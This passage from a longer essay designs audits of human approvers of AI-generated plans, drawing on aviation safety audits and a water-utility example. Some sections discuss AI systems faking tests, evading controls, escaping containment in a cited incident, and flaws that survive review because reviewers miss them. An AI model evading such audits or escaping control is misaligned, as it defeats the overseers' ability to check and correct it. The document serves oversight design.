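An organisation could separate these purposes, as airlines separate LOSA from line checks. It would use anonymous audits to measure how often approvers as a group understand what they sign, and named checks to decide whether each person may go on approving plans. The audits and checks should use different examiners and different plans, and no results should pass from the audits to the checks.

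For the anonymous track, an outside body draws signed plans at random and interviews the approver within a day or so. The auditor has to know who the approver is, as a LOSA observer knows the crew, but the employer gets only totals. The outside body must also keep the list of audited plans from the employer, because each plan carries the approver's signature. Everybody must know in advance about one exception, which is that the auditor will stop a plan if she finds that it is about to put people in serious danger.

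The named track can use announced interviews, planted errors in a practice system and a published pass mark. Approvers who fail should be able to appeal, and to train and try again. Like a line check, a pass shows what someone can do when they know they're being tested, while the anonymous audits show what approvers usually do. If 19 of 20 approvers pass the named check but the anonymous audits show that approvers don't understand a fifth of the plans they sign, more training is unlikely to help, because they probably have too many plans or too little time.

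The anonymous track can still have consequences, as long as they fall on the organisation. A company could commit in advance to giving each approver fewer plans if approvers fail too many audits in a month. This keeps much of what Bodkin and colleagues want from a pause without giving any approver a personal reason to bluff. Managers who dislike the rule may still pressure approvers or auditors.

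### Twenty approvers and 4,000 plans

Suppose a large water company has 20 approvers who each sign 200 AI-generated plans a month, or 4,000 in all. An outside body audits 60 of these a month, three from each approver, drawn at random. Each audit takes three hours, including preparation and the report, for a total of 180 hours a month. That is slightly more than one full-time auditor. (At the 45 hours per audit that Bodkin and colleagues expect for AI research, it would take about 17.)

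If all 60 explanations pass, then by the rule of three the group probably fails to understand less than about 5 percent of plans. Nearly 200 plans a month could still be poorly understood, or nearly 400 if the auditors miss half the failures.

The company's rule for reducing the workload might take effect when approvers fail seven or more of the 60 audits. If they really fail to understand 5 percent of plans, this would happen by chance in about 3 percent of months. If they fail to understand 20 percent, it would happen in about 97 percent of months.

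The same audits are a poor way to judge any one approver. Suppose 19 of the 20 approvers understand every plan they sign and the other fails to understand a fifth of his, or 40 a month. The group's failure rate is only 1 percent. He would pass all three of his monthly audits about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Over a year, he would have 36 audits and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing them all. But this helps the company only if someone adds up his results under his name, which the company promises never to do in the anonymous track.

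The company needs enough named audits of each approver to judge him separately. It also has to allow for examiners' mistakes. Suppose examiners wrongly fail one sound explanation in 20 and never pass a bad one. If the company audited each approver 36 times a year and suspended anyone after a single failure, it would suspend 84 percent of those who understood every plan. It can avoid most of these errors by waiting for more failures before it takes a closer look.

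| Named audits per approver in a year | Failures that lead to a closer look | Chance of flagging someone who fails to understand a fifth of plans | Chance of flagging someone who understands them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 56% | 14% |
| 12 | 2 | 82% | 12% |
| 36 | 5 | 95% | 3% |

One named audit a month for each approver would add 60 hours to the auditors' 180. Within a year, it would catch most people like the twentieth approver, but it would also wrongly flag about two of the 19 sound approvers. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a second examination by different examiners, but not if it leads to dismissal. These figures apply to unannounced audits of ordinary approvals. If the company announces the named audits, approvers who can understand plans but seldom make the effort will prepare and pass.

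As a compromise, the outside body could keep a private tally of each approver's failures in the anonymous track. After five failures in a year, it would offer the approver confidential coaching and tell the employer nothing. Approvers would have to agree to this beforehand, and some might trust the audits less. The company would also have to accept that the outside body won't identify an approver it knows often signs plans without checking them.

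Before it pays for any audits, the company should calculate whether approvers have time to understand the plans they sign. If each approver can spend two hours a day on plans, that gives them about 40 hours a month for 200 plans, or 12 minutes per plan. If a careful reading takes 30 minutes, each approver can understand at most 80 of the 200, and 60 passes out of 60 would be a reason to doubt the auditors. Lin and colleagues argue that when people can't realistically keep the understanding their role requires, an organisation should redesign the work, change the role or move the responsibility elsewhere. Here that would mean hiring 30 more approvers, or deciding which plans can go ahead without a signature.

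## Where the comparison with pilots and doctors fails

LOSA was designed for two pilots in a small cockpit, on a flight with a clear beginning and end. Airlines and air traffic authorities have since adapted it to quite different work, but observers in these adaptations did not have to judge whether someone understood a plan that a machine had written.

### From the cockpit to the control tower

By early 2005, Continental had used three trained dispatchers to observe routine dispatch work, and Don Gunther told the Flight Safety Foundation that the first data looked promising. The airline was also preparing to audit the ramp, where ground staff load and service aircraft. Several people work there at once in the open, so an observer can't follow everyone as easily as in a cockpit.

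For ramp and maintenance work, an industry task force replaced the observer's long narrative with checklists and space for comments, as Ma, Pedigo and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Line Operations Safety Audit Program*. Each form lists items in the order the job is done. Analysts can process checklists faster than narratives, but they have less text to help them correct a wrong code.

Continental's ramp audits had a comparison group, which is rare in this field. Two stations had the same ground safety programmes, and one added ramp audits in 2007. Between 2006 and 2009, damage caused by human error per 10,000 departures fell by 61 percent at the station with the audits and by 43 percent at the other. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a new manager at either station could account for the difference.

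In maintenance, an auditor noticed that Continental's mechanics needed three hours and a 37-page procedure to safely disable the movable parts on the front of a Boeing 767's wing. The airline cut the procedure to two pages, and the job now takes 30 to 45 minutes. At Air France, 26 mechanics made 186 observations, according to AeroSafety World's *Frontline Volunteers* (2016). The airline then changed how mechanics replace oxygen bottles, and gave them toolboxes with a fitted space for each tool so that they would notice a missing one. It had to write new sections of the observation form for workshops that take components apart. *The development and deployment of a maintenance operations safety survey* (Langer and Braithwaite, 2016) found that most threats and errors in routine maintenance were inconsequential, as they are in the cockpit.

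Trust was harder to transfer to maintenance and ramp work. Crayton, Hackworth and colleagues (2017), in *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA) in Maintenance and Ramp Environments*, surveyed about a dozen people who had worked on LOSA programmes in these settings. The ramp programmes had made between 200 and 11,000 observations, and the maintenance programmes between 5 and 30. Workers feared discipline, technicians were reluctant to let anyone watch them, and some maintenance programmes had become inactive. The organisers had changed "audit" to "assessment" in the name because it sounded softer.

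The version for air traffic control is called the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS). A controller's work has no take-off or landing to mark where an observation should start and stop, so observers settled on sessions of about an hour, according to Henry in *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS)*. They observe a working position rather than a named controller, to stress that they are assessing the system. In 6 to 10 percent of field-trial sessions, they saw incidents serious enough to require a report.

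The archive now holds more than 6,000 observations, according to Henry's later presentation, *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) and Threat and Error Management (TEM)*. In one case, tower controllers did not always look at the runway before clearing an aircraft to use it, because needless automated messages and sorting flight strips kept them looking down. Managers filtered out the messages and gave the sorting to an assistant. In another case, managers redesigned a notoriously messy piece of airspace, and follow-up surveys indicated that it had become less complex. Henry works for the organisation that runs these surveys and gives no figures for the improvement.

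Researchers adapted a scale for rating pilots' teamwork for use in operating theatres, with separate scores for surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses. Others counted small failures during operations and found that a second observer noticed many that the first had missed. *Developing Healthcare Team Observations for Patient Safety (HTOPS)* describes a version in which medical students observe everyday care.

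Observers of pilots and doctors could see at least part of what they were judging, but an approver's understanding of an AI-generated plan cannot be seen. The comparison has other difficulties too.

### No manual for understanding a plan

If a LOSA observer records an error, the roundtable can check it against the airline's manual, but no manual specifies what the duty manager must know before she signs the reservoir plan. Two auditors could hear the same explanation and disagree about whether it was good enough, as doctors do when they review charts without written criteria. The law offers little help because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, but doesn't clearly specify how well.

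However, written procedures are less reliable as a standard than they seem. Ma and colleagues report that Continental's trouble with approaches in 1996 came from ambiguous company standards rather than poor flying. In about half the sessions of one NOSS survey, tower controllers assigned headings to departing aircraft without consulting the departure controller. Observers recorded this as an error because it broke the rules, but managers then decided that the shortcut was safe and efficient and made it official. Even with a written rule, someone had to judge whether the rule made sense.

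The utility could also write a standard for each plan it audits. Before the interview, two engineers would list what a person must know to catch a dangerous mistake in the plan, such as which customers lose water if valve 6 sticks, or when it becomes too late to stop the work. The auditor would ask the manager to predict what happens in each case, since predictions are easier to mark than explanations, and compare her answers with a simulation of the pipes. Nuclear operators already take licensing exams, but Bodkin and colleagues note that those exams cover engineered systems based on well-understood theory. A water network is such a system, but the AI that plans its maintenance is not.

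Even a clear standard might measure the wrong thing. The utility could check by giving approvers plans with hidden flaws and comparing how many they catch with their interview results. If those who passed the interview catch 80 percent of the flaws and those who failed catch 40 percent, the interview measures something useful, but if both groups catch 60 percent, it probably measures how well people talk.

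### When the auditor can't follow the plan either

A pilot auditing a flight from the jump seat knows roughly what the crew should do next. But an AI-generated plan may be too difficult for both the approver and the auditor to judge. The auditor then can't tell a correct explanation from a fluent wrong one. A second auditor may not help, since two people who don't understand a plan can easily agree about it.

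Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have the same technical qualifications as experts in the work, plus the introduction a new technical employee would get. They would let auditors use AI to study the work but require them to run the meeting from their own understanding. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts. If they are right, most approvers currently need more time rather than more ability. That seems plausible for reservoir plans, but less so for research at the companies building the most advanced AI.

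Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that people learn to evaluate advanced AI by building it, so outsiders, including auditors, fall further behind every year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

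Checking a plan is often easier than making one. An engineer who could not have found the best order for closing sixty valves can still simulate that order and see whether the water pressure drops too far. But the simulation covers only what someone put into it, so if nobody entered the demand from a new hospital wing, a plan that leaves the wing without water will pass.

Another option is to have a second AI system explain the plan. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff had "really no choice" but to have another copy of a model read the first one's output. If both copies make the same mistaken assumption, the explanation will probably repeat it.

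The utility could refuse plans that its staff can't follow. Suppose the best plan moves sixty valves together and cuts pumping costs by 8 percent, while one that works through the town zone by zone cuts them by 5 percent. Giving up three percentage points of savings for a plan that an engineer can trace seems worthwhile. It would be harder to refuse an obscure plan that was expected to keep the taps running through a drought. The rule should also do more than limit length, because even a one-page plan can depend on an assumption that nobody has noticed. The utility could require that staff be able to explain every important assumption and how to stop the work at each stage.

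### Flaws that reviewers tend to miss

A thunderstorm occurs whether or not an observer is on board, but an AI system's mistakes may depend on what reviewers notice, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If developers train the system partly on whether reviewers approve its plans, reviewers will reject plans with flaws they can see, and training will make those flaws rarer. Training will do nothing to remove the flaws reviewers miss, because they approve those plans.

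In the invented example below, auditors find 90 percent of conspicuous flaws and 10 percent of flaws that look sound. Each flawed plan has one flaw, and the system produces the same number of plans before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with a conspicuous flaw | 900 | 90 |
| Plans with a flaw that looks sound | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws auditors would find | 820 | 91 |
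| Flaws auditors would miss | 180 | 99 |
| Share of flaws missed | 18% | 52% |

The system has improved, since it makes far fewer flawed plans. But the auditors now miss more than half of the remaining flaws, and they cannot tell this from their own count.

Deliberate evasion is a more troubling possibility. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which AI systems faked tests or got around controls. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another organisation's systems. Neither example shows that a planning system would save its bad plans for times when nobody was checking, but both are good reasons not to assume that its failures are unrelated to whether anyone is checking.

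Random selection is a strong defence against this kind of evasion, because a system that can't predict which plans auditors will draw can't confine its bad plans to the ones they won't check. This holds even if the failures themselves aren't random.

The timing of the audits still matters, because a software update can change every plan overnight. The water company with 4,000 plans and 60 audits a month averages 200 plans and three audits each working day. If an update puts a flaw into half of one day's plans, the auditors have about an 88 percent chance of drawing at least one flawed plan. If the company saves money by doing all 60 audits in one week, on that week's plans, the chance falls to about 25 percent. Airlines can leave three years between audits because crews' habits usually change more slowly than software.

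Sampling a flawed plan is of little use if the auditor doesn't recognise the flaw. The company can measure how often auditors recognise flaws by planting flawed plans for them as well as for approvers. If auditors catch 45 out of 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 79 to 96 percent. That estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and engineers will tend to plant flaws that people like them can imagine.

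A harder test would use an AI system told to write the most convincing bad plans it can. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its safeguards catch the sabotage. They note that the proposal mainly tests automated safeguards, but a company could test people in the same way. If reviewers caught 90 percent of the engineers' flaws and 30 percent of the AI system's, the company would know that its ordinary audits overstated how well reviewers catch bad plans. It would have to keep these results out of the planning system's training data, because they show which flaws reviewers miss.

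### When one bad plan is enough

Most errors that LOSA observers record do no harm, so an airline can learn a lot from counting them while the second pilot, the controllers and the aircraft's warning systems protect the flight in progress.

Checking a sample of ordinary cases can miss some dangers. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues explain that the software relied on a single sensor. An observer on an ordinary flight would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the weakness mattered only when that sensor failed. A plan for a reservoir could have a similar weakness that nobody sees until a pump breaks down.

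Auditing a sample is also unlikely to stop any particular bad plan. If the water company audits 60 of its 4,000 plans after approvers have signed them, the other 3,940 go ahead without an audit. Suppose 40 plans a month are high-stakes, meaning that a mistake could contaminate the water or cut off a hospital. A random sample of 60 would include fewer than one of them on average. The company should have a second person review all 40 before anyone carries them out, which would take 120 hours a month at three hours each.

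A second reviewer helps more if they are independent of the first. If one high-stakes plan in 1,000 has a disastrous flaw, and approvers miss half of those flaws, the company will carry out a disastrous plan about once every four years. A second reviewer who catches 80 percent of what the first missed would reduce that to about once in 21 years. One who learned the job in the same office as the first, and catches only 20 percent, would reduce it to about once in five years.

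Someone also has to decide which plans are high-stakes, and the AI system that wrote them shouldn't make the final decision. If ten dangerous plans a month end up in the ordinary pile, a random sample of 60 from that pile has a 14 percent chance of including at least one. Over a year, the chance rises to 84 percent. Random audits are therefore a useful but slow check on the sorting.

The company can also watch the work as it happens. Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management*, want airlines to do this with flights. If data suggested that an approach was becoming unstable, a monitoring system would alert the crew in time to break it off. They acknowledge that these systems can produce false alarms and overload crews. The utility could lower its reservoir in stages and stop if the pressure fell faster than the plan predicted.

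Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar rule for releasing AI systems. Each new stage should require positive evidence of safety, and the people who can halt a release should be independent of those who want it to go ahead. Stages don't help if the first step is irreversible, such as letting untreated water into the mains. If a plan includes such a step and nobody can follow the reasoning for it, the utility shouldn't carry it out.

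### How safeguards wear away

An organisation could adopt all of these measures and then slowly relax them, through the same normalisation of deviance that ICAO sees in crews' everyday shortcuts. The idea comes from research on the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found eroded seals in its booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch in January 1986, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

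Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to the same process. Competition discourages caution, and companies treat earlier releases that caused no disaster as evidence that the next one is safe. Warnings may not reach the people who make decisions, and outside oversight is weak. Staff can follow every rule and still drift towards an accident. At the utility, after thirty-one successful plans, whoever approves them might sign the thirty-second a little more quickly. The audits could also contribute, because after a year in which all 720 explanations passed, managers might reasonably propose fewer audits, even though a new version of the AI system was about to write the plans.

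The case for drift at AI companies rests mainly on analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, which can show how drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster. They concede that AI companies' changes to their safety policies could be signs of learning rather than drift. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors.

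The tower controllers' shortcut is hard to classify for the same reason. They routinely broke a rule, and managers responded by changing it. Henry presents this as learning, which it may well have been, but doesn't explain how the managers established that the shortcut was safe. If the utility's approvers keep skipping a check, managers should have better grounds for abolishing it than the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far. They could, for example, simulate what would happen without it.

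Outsiders may notice drift that insiders have stopped seeing. When Henry presented early NOSS results, controllers recognised their own work and made comments such as "You've got us". The staff who formally check controllers were more surprised than other groups. But outsiders can become too close to the people they oversee. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

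Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also standardise contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, so a major update to the water company's planning system would cancel its good audit results, and the auditors would have to start counting again.
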